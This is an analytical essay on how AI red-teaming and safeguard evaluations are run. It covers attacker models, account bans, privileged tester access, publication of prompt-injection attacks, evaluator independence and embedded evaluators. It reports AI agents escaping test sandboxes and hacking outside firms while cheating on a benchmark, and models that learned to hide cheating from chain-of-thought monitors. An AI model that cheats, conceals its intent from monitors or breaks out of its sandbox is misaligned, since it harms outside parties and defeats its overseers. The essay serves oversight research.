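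Part of this gain comes from how Wei and colleagues count successes. The baseline gets one attempt, while the improved agent gets credit if any of several attempts works. That is fair for an environment the attacker can reset, but it overstates the gain for a single attempt on a live target. The test is also small and the model is old, so the 40% figure won't carry over to current systems. The result does show that limiting the attacker to one attempt with the standard agent is unrealistic when a better attack costs $36. Wei and colleagues recommend increasing the number and length of attempts until the results stop improving.

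Practice can help even when the attacker has only one chance at the real target. In another experiment, Wei and colleagues trained the model on 33 of its own successful runs on practice puzzles, and it then did better on puzzles it hadn't seen. Similarly, the paying user can practice on an invented inbox before sending anything to the victim.

With the email assistant, the feedback an attacker gets depends on their goal as well as their access. If the hostile message tells the assistant to forward a contract to the attacker, even a stranger knows the attack worked when the contract arrives. If the goal is to make the user miss a deadline, the stranger may never find out whether it worked. A tester playing the stranger should therefore get the judge's verdict in the first case but not the second.

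Answers about biological misuse are probably much harder for an attacker to judge. A novice can see that a model has answered, but may not know whether the instructions are sound. A mistake might show up only after weeks of laboratory work, and the novice might not be able to tell which step caused it. A tester who hears from an expert judge that an answer is accurate has a large advantage over this attacker.

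Clymer and colleagues propose that the developer grade each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for an answer as helpful as one from the model without safeguards. The grades are useful for measuring risk, but testers who see them know when to stop searching. A novice attacker wouldn't see them, and might accept a useless answer or give up on a correct one. A realistic test of a novice attacker would therefore record the grades but hide them from the testers.

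### How much a ban reduces the risk

Suppose a paying user is practising attacks on the email assistant, and each attempt has an independent 0.5% chance of success. By the earlier formula for repeated tries, 200 attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success. If the provider bans the account after 20 attempts and the attacker gives up, the chance is only 9.5%. A tester whose account can't be banned would therefore greatly overestimate the product's vulnerability to this attacker.

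If the attacker opens new accounts, the ban makes success harder without preventing it. Ten accounts with 20 attempts each bring the chance back to 63%. On average, the attacker would need between ten and eleven accounts to succeed once. If identity checks mean that each replacement takes two days to arrange, the bans add about 19 days. That might be enough to stop someone with a grudge, but not a criminal group with a supply of accounts.

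Clymer and colleagues' test counts the time an attacker would lose to bans. In the main evaluation, the organisers don't ban testers, but tell them when they would have been banned and add a penalty to the time they have spent. A separate team measures how long it takes to get past the identity checks, and experts estimate the time for methods that testers can't legally try. Wang and colleagues argue more simply that realistic attacks on a closed model should assume a limited number of queries, because the provider can ban users and fix the weakness.

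The time penalty is better for most products because a fixed limit treats every ban as final. The penalty also keeps skilled testers working instead of waiting for new accounts. But a tester who risks only a worse score may be bolder than a criminal who could be reported to the police, so the results may still overstate how many attempts a real attacker would make.

In practice the limit isn't exactly 20 attempts, because the attacker doesn't know which one will trigger a ban. Let p be the chance that an attempt succeeds and b the chance that a failed attempt leads to a ban. The chance of succeeding before the first ban is then

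p / (p + (1 − p)b).

If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success (p) and a 5% chance of getting the attacker banned (b), the attacker has a 9.1% chance of succeeding before being banned. Halving the chance of a ban raises this to about 17%, as does doubling the attack's success rate. It therefore matters that the UK AI Security Institute's later attacks on ChatGPT agent set off many moderation flags.

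All these calculations assume that attempts are independent, but often they aren't. The table compares three situations with the same average success rate of 0.5% over 200 attempts.

| How the attempts are related | Chance of success in 20 attempts | Chance of success in 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Every attempt is independent | 9.5% | 63% |
| One attacker in 20 has a method that works 10% of the time, and the rest have one that never works | 4.4% | 5.0% |
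| The attacker learns, so the chance rises steadily from almost zero to 1% | 1.0% | 63% |

If most attackers are repeating a method that can't work, extra attempts, bans and new accounts make almost no difference. If attackers learn as they go, an early ban is very effective against those who give up, but those who open another account keep what they have learned. Unlike an overall success rate, a tester's log can help distinguish these cases by showing whether successes cluster in a few methods and whether they become more common over time.

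Wang and colleagues also ask how many malicious users there are, a number that is easy to leave out of a threat model. If 100 people independently make 20 attempts each, the chance that at least one of them succeeds is over 99.9%. This hardly matters for the missed deadline, because each attacker has their own victim. But if one person finds a universal jailbreak and publishes it, the others don't need to search for one.

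When attackers share jailbreaks, fixing them quickly helps more than banning users. In Clymer and colleagues' example, the developer pays people who report jailbreaks, buys jailbreaks on the black market if a novice could afford them, and updates the safeguards every 24 hours. A threat model for this developer's product should state how long a published attack would keep working.

### Where the published guidance differs

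The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* asks developers to state, before gathering evidence, what their safeguards must prevent. It also recommends naming the attackers they have considered and the assumptions they have made. CSET, Microsoft, and Wang and colleagues at Scale AI also base the test on the threat model. There is more disagreement about what the threat model should contain.

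CSET and Clymer and colleagues disagree on whether testers should match the attacker or exceed them. CSET recommends tools that give testers access similar to the relevant attacker's. It compares this to a bank testing its vault, which would give its testers lockpicks if it feared burglars or personnel files if it feared someone who manipulates staff. Clymer and colleagues want testers to have at least the access and resources of a novice attacker, and to be more competent on average.

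Both approaches are reasonable because they answer different questions. An owner who wants to know which of two weaknesses a stranger is more likely to exploit should imitate the stranger. An owner who has to show that a risk is low should use stronger testers, to leave a margin for error. The testers' results give an upper bound on what attackers can do only under the conditions in the previous section.

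Researchers also disagree about how sophisticated the attacks should be. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend trying simple techniques and attacks on the whole system first, because real attackers are more likely to use them. They cite a study of 100 phishing pages that had apparently fooled an automated detector, mostly with simple tricks such as cropping or stretching a logo. Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the defence and has plenty of computing power.

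Microsoft's advice is sensible for deciding what to test first, but it is a weaker reason to leave out sophisticated attacks, because the evidence comes from what attackers did when such attacks required rare skills. Automated attackers such as GPT-Red could make these attacks much cheaper. The skill and budget fields should therefore reflect what an attacker could buy or download during the product's lifetime. The institute also recommends repeating safeguard assessments regularly as new jailbreaks appear.

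CSET and Microsoft also include people who mean no harm. One of CSET's examples is a chatbot that gives false legal advice to a user who doesn't realize it is wrong. The institute's guidance and Clymer and colleagues' safety case cover only deliberate misuse. Accidental failures deserve testing too, but it is clearer to test for them separately because an innocent user has no attack budget or fear of detection.

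Wang and colleagues would judge success by the product's own safety rules, since a writing assistant for novelists and a maths tutor for children should refuse different things. Microsoft's team starts from real-world harm and sometimes looks for kinds of harm nobody has defined yet. Using the product's rules makes a verdict easier to check, but an owner could pass the test by writing lax rules. Wang and colleagues partly address this by asking testers to look for harms the rules don't cover, and accept that such a test may still miss wider risks to society.

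### Reporting both results

A report on a red-teaming exercise should give the results of the privileged and realistic tests side by side and list every privilege that separates them. For the email assistant and the paying user, with invented figures, it might look like this:

| | Privileged test | Realistic test |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios with at least one working attack | 24 of 40 | 9 of 40 |
| Time per tester | 40 hours | 40 hours |
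| Target | Full product | Full product |
| Victim's inbox | Visible | Hidden |
| Tool calls | Visible | Visible while practising |
| Reasoning trace | Raw text | Hidden |
| Safety monitor's rules | Full text | Hidden |
| Feedback | Score and explanation | What the product shows |
| Bans | Switched off | Time penalty for each one |

The owner can use the 24 scenarios to decide what to fix, and the 9 to estimate what a paying user could find in 40 hours. The difference of 15 is the combined effect of all the privileges in the table.

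The realistic and privileged tests need different testers with similar skills, because someone who has read the monitor's rules can't forget them. If the owner has only one team, it should do the realistic test first. The team will then start the privileged test with some experience, so the report should mention the order and warn that the difference between the results may overstate the effect of privileged access.

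It is also worth sending the finished attacks from the privileged test to new inboxes under realistic conditions. If 20 of the 24 still work, a leak would be serious, even though a paying user would probably not have discovered most of them.

The report should also state the time limit and stopping rule. Wang and colleagues point out that a team that stops after one successful jailbreak would report a success rate of 100%, no matter how many later attempts might have failed. They also recommend allowing for a larger gap between the test and reality when testers substitute a harmless task for a dangerous one, so the report should list any such substitution alongside the privileges.

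The list of privileges should have a date, since access that is unusual today may become ordinary. If the provider starts showing users the raw reasoning, or someone publishes the monitor's rules, a paying user gains access that only the privileged testers had, and the owner needs to rerun the realistic test.

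## The ethics of privileged access

Privileged access can help protect people who never agreed to bear an AI system's risks. But it can also give more people access to dangerous material, expose users' data, and leave testers dependent on the company they are supposed to check. Most of these objections are reasons to attach conditions to access rather than refuse it, but the companies being tested currently set most of those conditions.

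### The case for access

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's internal AI agents hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic's Claude models also escaped supposedly sealed test environments and got into outside organisations' systems. The victims had no say in how OpenAI and Anthropic ran those tests.

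Ordinary products also create risks for people who don't use them. Someone who installs the email assistant accepts some risk, but a colleague whose email about a deadline it hides never agreed to that risk. The colleague can't inspect the assistant, so someone else has to. This is a strong argument for outside inspection, but a weaker one for letting the developer choose the inspectors, because the colleague has no say in that choice either.

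Privileged access also lets testers look for problems earlier. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (Apollo Research, 2026) argues that tests of a finished model couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. It adds that some of the worst risks may come from models a company uses internally before release, and that these risks depend partly on the company's own controls. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it was trying to become an embedded evaluator, an outside tester who works inside the company. Its point about timing is still sound, but nobody has measured how many more failures testers find with deeper access.

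A developer that judges its own product has a conflict of interest, because finding a serious fault may delay a launch. This is one reason to involve outside reviewers, who can also improve the developer's methods. Before releasing its gpt-oss open-weight models, OpenAI tried to estimate how dangerous they could become if someone fine-tuned them for biological or cyber attacks. It spent several weeks sharing its methods and results with outside assessors, and says their feedback changed the final process. It also published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others.

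### Dangerous findings

A tester with a helpful-only model may receive instructions that the public product would refuse to give. Even a tester without one may discover a jailbreak that nobody else knows, and Ahmad and colleagues warn that exposing it could speed up misuse.

The usual reply is that the tester didn't create the weakness, and an attacker might have found it anyway. That is convincing for a jailbreak but less so for a hazardous answer, which didn't exist until the tester asked for it. Testers should therefore collect no more of such an answer than the judge needs and delete it afterwards. With attacks, the main decision is who gets to see them.

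The indirect prompt injection competition and D-REX, the benchmark of hostile system prompts, made different decisions.

| Material | Injection competition | D-REX |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 95 public, all against the open-weight model Qwen | Private, apart from shortened excerpts |
| Test environment | Public | Private |
| Models' reasoning | Not part of the release | Private, apart from excerpts in the paper |
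| Developers who want to test a model | Can run their own attacks, or request a test on the full benchmark | Submit the model and receive summary figures |
| Partner AI companies | Receive attacks on their own models and on open-weight models | No sharing described |
| UK and US government institutes | Receive everything | No sharing described |

Dziemian and colleagues published only 95 of the 2,679 attacks in the competition's benchmark. They chose ones that hadn't worked on any closed model, which limits the damage the attacks can do. Anyone can download Qwen and look for similar attacks in private, so publishing these probably helped attackers only a little.

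Still, the choice protected some people more than others. OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Meta helped design the competition, and none of the public attacks worked on their closed models. Alibaba, which makes Qwen, isn't among the partners named in the paper. Companies that had built products on Qwen bore whatever risk the release created.

Krishna and colleagues released less of D-REX, and even developers who submit a model don't see its outputs or reasoning. This secrecy protects the benchmark, but a developer who learns only that 40% of attacks succeeded doesn't know what to fix. The secrecy also makes errors harder for outsiders to find. The mismatch in the conspiracy scenario's scoring rules was visible only because the paper printed that judge's instructions. Publishing every scenario's scoring rules would therefore be worthwhile, even if the attacks stay private.

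Telling only the target's owner about an attack may not be enough, because attacks often work on other companies' models too, as those that beat Claude Opus 4.5 did. A tester who has promised one company confidentiality may therefore find a weakness in a rival's product and be unable to warn the rival. Sending the attacks to a government institute, as Dziemian and colleagues did, lets someone outside the companies pass on the warning. An access agreement could allow testers to share attacks in this way.

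### Trade secrets and user data

A rival could use raw reasoning traces to train its own model to reason the same way, a technique called distillation. Source code and training data would reveal even more. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, Anthropic and OpenAI worry that outside evaluators working in their offices could take such information to competitors.

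One safeguard is a secure environment, which is a computer system that the owner controls. Testers can read traces and run tests there but can't copy anything out without permission. The owner can also record which traces each tester opens and limit how many, since a tester who wants to know why 50 attacks failed needs only those 50 traces.

These controls can also let the company watch its inspectors. Reuters reports that the two companies discussed having their own staff observe embedded teams and barring evaluators from working at two labs at once. Observers might discourage testers from following an awkward lead, and might learn in advance what a report will criticise. A log that an independent person checks only after a suspected leak would protect the secrets with less interference. The ban on working at two labs is easier to defend, but skilled evaluators are scarce, so it would leave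 fewer available to each lab.

Zero data retention protects the tester instead. The owner agrees not to store the tester's inputs or the model's replies, so it can't study the test questions or train a later model on them. OpenAI offers this to outside assessors "where needed". But the owner then has no record to use in investigating a tester who misuses access, and may be unable to reproduce a failure. A tester can partly solve the second problem by keeping their own encrypted record and handing over only the conversations the owner needs to fix a fault.

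Neither measure protects users' privacy if testers read their conversations. Red teamers can usually work with invented data instead. An invented inbox, for example, is good enough for most attacks on the email assistant. But someone investigating whether a safety monitor missed real misuse may need real conversations. The company should then remove names and other identifying details first, and give testers only the conversations relevant to the question.

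### Who pays the testers

OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in money or in free use of its models, and says that payment never depends on the results, though some assessors decline it. According to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR takes no compensation for its risk assessments, but companies do give it access to their models and free tokens to use them.

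A fixed fee removes the most obvious incentive to please the company, but the evaluator still has a reason to want to be invited back. Suppose a firm earns $200,000 for each assessment and expects five more. A harsh report that ends the relationship would cost it $1 million, even though no single payment depended on its findings. An unpaid evaluator can face similar pressure, because it can't do its work if the company stops providing access.

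Anthropic and Accenture's other business together makes the conflict worse. Anthropic chose Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work directly. Faculty, Accenture's AI business, will lead it. Tom's Guide reports that the companies had already set up a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have significant other business with the labs they assess. Their proposal is a reasonable minimum, though the signatories may be competing with Accenture for the same work.

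Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, says in CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) that evaluators need a viable business model. One possibility is for every developer to contribute to a common fund, from which an independent body would pay evaluators. Developers would still pay for evaluations, but they couldn't reward or punish a particular evaluator. Anthropic has also discussed pilots with nonprofits that would use their own funding.

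### Who decides what testers can publish

OpenAI requires outside assessors to sign confidentiality agreements, and it reviews and approves their publications. It says the review is to protect confidential information and check factual accuracy. In November 2025 it published illustrative excerpts from its contracts, which may come from different agreements:

- Testers may use their work for non-commercial research, but OpenAI must approve any publication in writing.
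- Confidential information includes the outputs of models that are still unreleased on the proposed publication date, and anything that testers discover by using them.
- In one excerpt, the terms of the contract are also confidential.
- In another, confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets. That excerpt also exempts non-commercial research on the version available to the public.

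Under the second of these terms, deeper access can leave a tester less free to publish. Suppose a tester finds a serious fault in a helpful-only model. OpenAI may release the ordinary product a month later, but it will probably never release the helpful-only model, so the finding remains confidential. A tester who found the same fault in the public product would have a better chance of publishing it.

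Developers have good reasons to read a report before it comes out. They may notice that the tester used the wrong settings, or ask for time to fix a fault. But neither requires a veto. A contract could give the developer 30 days to correct errors and identify specific secrets, then leave the conclusions to the tester. It could also let the tester state how much the developer had removed.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that external evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and days later OpenAI promised "editorial independence". But people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that in early October both companies were still seeking strict control over publications.

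Both companies gave Reuters a different account. Anthropic said that evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish, but that it reserves the right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI said that it redacts confidential information, doesn't seek approval over the full text, and lets evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions. The terms OpenAI described are less restrictive than the written approval in its 2025 excerpts.

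Control over which evidence is published can matter as much as control over the conclusions. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each participating company gave METR raw reasoning traces and non-public information about how it used and monitored its models. METR wrote a private report for each company, the companies approved which non-public information it could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report. This process protects the companies' secrets and leaves the conclusions to METR, but readers may have to accept a conclusion without seeing the facts behind it.

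OpenAI's 2026 agreement with Apollo has a similar weakness. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports, citing TechCrunch, that Apollo can publish independent conclusions but OpenAI can limit the evidence that supports them. OpenAI may withhold information for security reasons, to protect intellectual property or because sharing it isn't technically feasible, but it agreed not to withhold information merely because it is unfavourable. An outsider would find it hard to tell whether OpenAI had withheld something for a permitted reason or because it was unfavourable, since a damaging fact can also be a trade secret.

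A more useful protection is the right to describe the limits of the work. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research calls this "meta-transparency" and says that OpenAI agreed to it. Apollo could, for example, report that it asked for certain training records and didn't get them. This would help readers judge how much weight to give a favourable conclusion, without revealing any secrets. The excerpted contract that makes its own terms confidential would prevent some of this disclosure.

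Testers also need the developer's staff to feel free to talk to them. OpenAI dismissed three employees in the autumn of 2026 for breaking its rules on sensitive information, according to CNBC. Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this, and the published facts don't settle who is right. The dispute alone could make other employees cautious. OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, although Apollo can suggest names. A written rule protecting staff who answer evaluators' questions honestly would help.

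### Who gets access

AI companies usually choose their own testers. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that this can give those testers an unfair advantage in research or business, because they see a new model before anyone else. An academic tester could publish first, and a company with early access could build a product around abilities that its competitors don't yet know about.

The choice of testers also affects which failures they find. OpenAI chooses testers based on the risks it has in mind. For GPT-4, it gave priority to fields such as natural science and cybersecurity; for DALL-E 3, it gave more weight to bias and misinformation. This is sensible, but people it didn't invite may know about a risk it hasn't considered.

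Not everyone can have a helpful-only model, so a company has to address this objection without giving everyone equal access. It can publish its selection criteria, invite applications and change some of its testers each time. It can also delay publications or products that depend on early access until it releases the model to the public.

Researchers without an invitation can still attack the public product, but doing so may break its terms of service. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, argue that fear of losing an account or facing legal action discourages good-faith research. They consider company-run access programmes an inadequate substitute because these favour certain researchers and aren't independent of the company.

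One proposal is for companies to promise not to take legal action over good-faith safety research (a legal safe harbour) and not to suspend researchers' accounts for it (a technical safe harbour). One objection is that a criminal whose account is banned could also claim to be a researcher. To deal with this, a company could let an independent body, such as a university, vouch for researchers in advance, or it could review bans on appeal. Either would be slower than an automatic exemption but much harder to abuse.

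Researchers also need somewhere to report what they find. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre and colleagues, recommends standard reports for AI flaws, disclosure programmes that cover more than security bugs, and a way to pass reports to every affected company. The last would help a tester who finds an attack that works on several models.

Safe harbour lets more people do black-box testing without fear, though it gives no one privileged access. The choice of privileged testers then matters less, because a company can no longer avoid scrutiny just by inviting friendly ones.

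### What testers earn and what they read

Many red-teaming competitions pay only prizes. The prompt injection competition had a prize pool of $40,000 for 464 participants, or $86 each on average and about 15 cents per attempt. If each attempt took two minutes, that comes to $4.42 an hour. Even if the 50 most active participants, who made most of the attempts, had won all the money, they would have earned only about $5 an hour.

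The two-minute figure is a guess, and some participants surely took part for fun, practice or reputation. People may reasonably enter a contest that pays most of them nothing. Such contests are harder to defend when a developer relies on them for work it would otherwise pay for. The partner companies received attack data, including attacks from people who won no prize, that they could use to make their models more robust.

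Prizes also pay only for successful attacks, so someone who spends 40 hours failing to break a model earns nothing, even though they have produced useful evidence that it is robust. A fixed payment for serious work, with a bonus for important findings, would be fairer and would encourage testers to report failures honestly.

Red teaming can also distress the testers. In D-REX's scenarios, they tried to make a children's chatbot introduce sexual content and to make a therapy tool discredit the identity of gay and lesbian clients. Ahmad and colleagues warn that thinking like an attacker and handling harmful content can cause psychological harm, especially to members of marginalised groups. They don't give figures on how often this happens.

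*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) reports that, according to informal feedback, its testers enjoyed the work. This is reassuring but weak evidence, because people who found the work upsetting may have been more likely to leave.

Access to a model's reasoning can expose testers to more harmful content. In one D-REX example, a model planned nuclear annihilation in its reasoning while answering a question about breakfast. An ordinary user would have seen only an answer about yogurt and oats, but a tester had to read the plan to find out whether the attack had worked.

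Ahmad and colleagues recommend mental health support, fair pay and informed consent. Informed consent is difficult to give in advance because neither the tester nor the company knows what the model will write. Testers should therefore be able to leave a scenario at any point without losing pay, which a prize contest doesn't allow. Companies could also use a program to screen traces and hide the worst passages until the tester chooses to open them.

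### When training sees the reasoning

Red teamers who read traces produce examples of harmful reasoning with judgements attached, which a developer may want to use for training. Using these examples to reward or punish a model for what it writes in its trace could make future red teaming less effective.

Suppose a model cheats on a coding task and writes in its reasoning trace that it plans to. A grader that sees the trace gives it a low score. The model can get a better score next time by not cheating, or by cheating without mentioning it. If the grader can't detect the cheating any other way, both approaches earn the same reward, and training may encourage either.

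In *CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 paper from OpenAI, researchers used GPT-4o to read the reasoning of a more capable model as it worked on coding tasks. This monitor caught cheating much more often than one that saw only actions and outputs. When the researchers then penalised a model during training for the cheating that the monitor found in its reasoning, the model learned to hide its intentions while still cheating at a significant rate.

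Developers can also do this by accident. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* (2026) disclosed that graders had seen the reasoning of several recent models during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. OpenAI found the error by running an automatic detector it had built on past training. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of trajectories.

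OpenAI concluded that the error probably hadn't made the models' reasoning much less useful to a monitor. Seeing the reasoning had no easily measurable effect on graders' scores, and OpenAI's measure of how well monitors can use the reasoning stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on that measure, but it didn't repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

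OpenAI gave an early draft to Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI. Redwood's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with OpenAI. The reviewer writes that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the error would otherwise have caused. He sees perhaps a 3% chance that the training taught the models to leave out worrying things, such as a desire for power.

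Seeing the reasoning may still affect graders' decisions in rare cases. OpenAI found that graders who saw the reasoning disagreed with graders who didn't about as often as two graders without the reasoning disagreed when their instructions differed slightly. If that baseline disagreement is 3%, the comparison could easily miss an effect that occurs in 1% of cases.

Redwood describes a scenario consistent with OpenAI's published evidence. A model mentions a harmful goal in 0.1% of the affected trajectories, and the grader lowers its score only in those. That would be 15 in every million trajectories (the review has 150, apparently a slip). The model might learn to stop mentioning the goal without otherwise changing its reasoning, so OpenAI's general measure would stay the same. OpenAI staff told Redwood that they thought this unlikely but couldn't share their reasons.

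Whether so few examples could change a model depends on the total amount of training, which OpenAI treats as commercially sensitive. The reviewer calls this total the most important fact missing from OpenAI's report. He also writes that the report would not convince a reader who assumed that OpenAI had selected its evidence to reassure people. This illustrates the conflict over publication, because outsiders need a trade secret to judge the risk. OpenAI did add answers to Redwood's most important questions before it published.

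Anthropic has made the same kind of mistake. Redwood reports that graders had access to the reasoning in 8% of reinforcement learning episodes for Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Redwood's earlier post, *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, had praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding this error. OpenAI's own scan later showed that OpenAI had made it too, which suggests that outsiders can't rely on a developer's reputation for care.

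Developers can still use what red teamers find in traces to fix the software around the model, improve a separate monitor or add the attack to a set of tests. But no grader should reward the model for a cleaner-looking trace. Even this restriction doesn't give complete protection. Redwood notes that training on a model's outputs can also change its reasoning, and that a new model may learn bad habits by training on an older model's text.

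An access agreement should therefore say how the developer may use testers' judgements of reasoning, and let someone check that the developer complies. OpenAI's agreement with Apollo could allow this, because it covers reasoning traces and rewards from reinforcement learning runs.

### Legal duties and promises

The law requires few of the protections described here. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, including with adversarial attacks, but doesn't require outside testers. The European Commission can carry out its own evaluation, appoint independent experts to help, demand access to the model, and fine a developer that refuses.

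The EU's Code of Practice is more specific about outside evaluators. Signatories agree to have independent evaluators test their models before release, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified. Signing is voluntary. Companies that sign use the code to show that they comply with the Act, and those that don't, such as Meta, which declined in 2025, have to show this in another way.

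The Code also covers models already on the market. Signatories agree to give outside evaluators free access to the most capable version, its reasoning where available, and the version with the fewest safeguards. They promise not to train on the evaluators' inputs or outputs without permission, and not to retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules. These promises are close to the safe harbour Longpre and colleagues proposed, but they protect only evaluators the developer has accepted, not every researcher with an account.

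In the United States, the main commitments of September 2026 are promises.

| Arrangement | Status | Commitment on outside testing |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pledge | Voluntary | Embedded evaluators with access like an employee's |
| OpenAI's pledge | Voluntary | The same |
| White House accord, signed by six companies | Voluntary | Work with an independent external auditor or evaluator |

NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a "lopsided power dynamic" between evaluators and the companies they assess, with no uniform rules in place. The accord doesn't change this, because a company that chooses its own auditor and defines the auditor's job could satisfy the accord with a narrow review.

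In November 2026, OpenAI turned part of its pledge into contracts with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, METR will study alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse models during training. Six people from Apollo will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine their developer's control.

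Depending on the assessment, Apollo's evaluators can see source code, training data, monitoring systems and intermediate versions of models, and can talk to the staff responsible. This is much deeper access than most outside testers have had, but it covers only agreed claims, models and periods. Apollo might have no right to look into something odd in another project, whereas an employee who noticed it could ask a colleague.

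For this reason, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), welcomes the agreements but concludes that they don't meet OpenAI's pledge of employee-level access. He also notes that OpenAI linked the agreements to the White House accord, which asks for less, and didn't mention the earlier pledge. His reading is fair, although companies restrict their own employees' access too, and neither company had defined "employee-level" precisely.

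In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings don't affect the company's decisions. The November agreements provide some of that access, but the published terms don't oblige OpenAI to delay or change a model because of what the evaluators find.

A contract is more dependable than a pledge because the evaluator can enforce it. But the people exposed to the risks can't enforce it, and the company can decline to renew it. Access can also end from one model to the next, as it reportedly did for the UK AI Security Institute with Claude Mythos 5.1. OpenAI calls its agreements a first phase and plans further embedded work, but it hasn't committed to a date for giving outsiders the access it promised in September.
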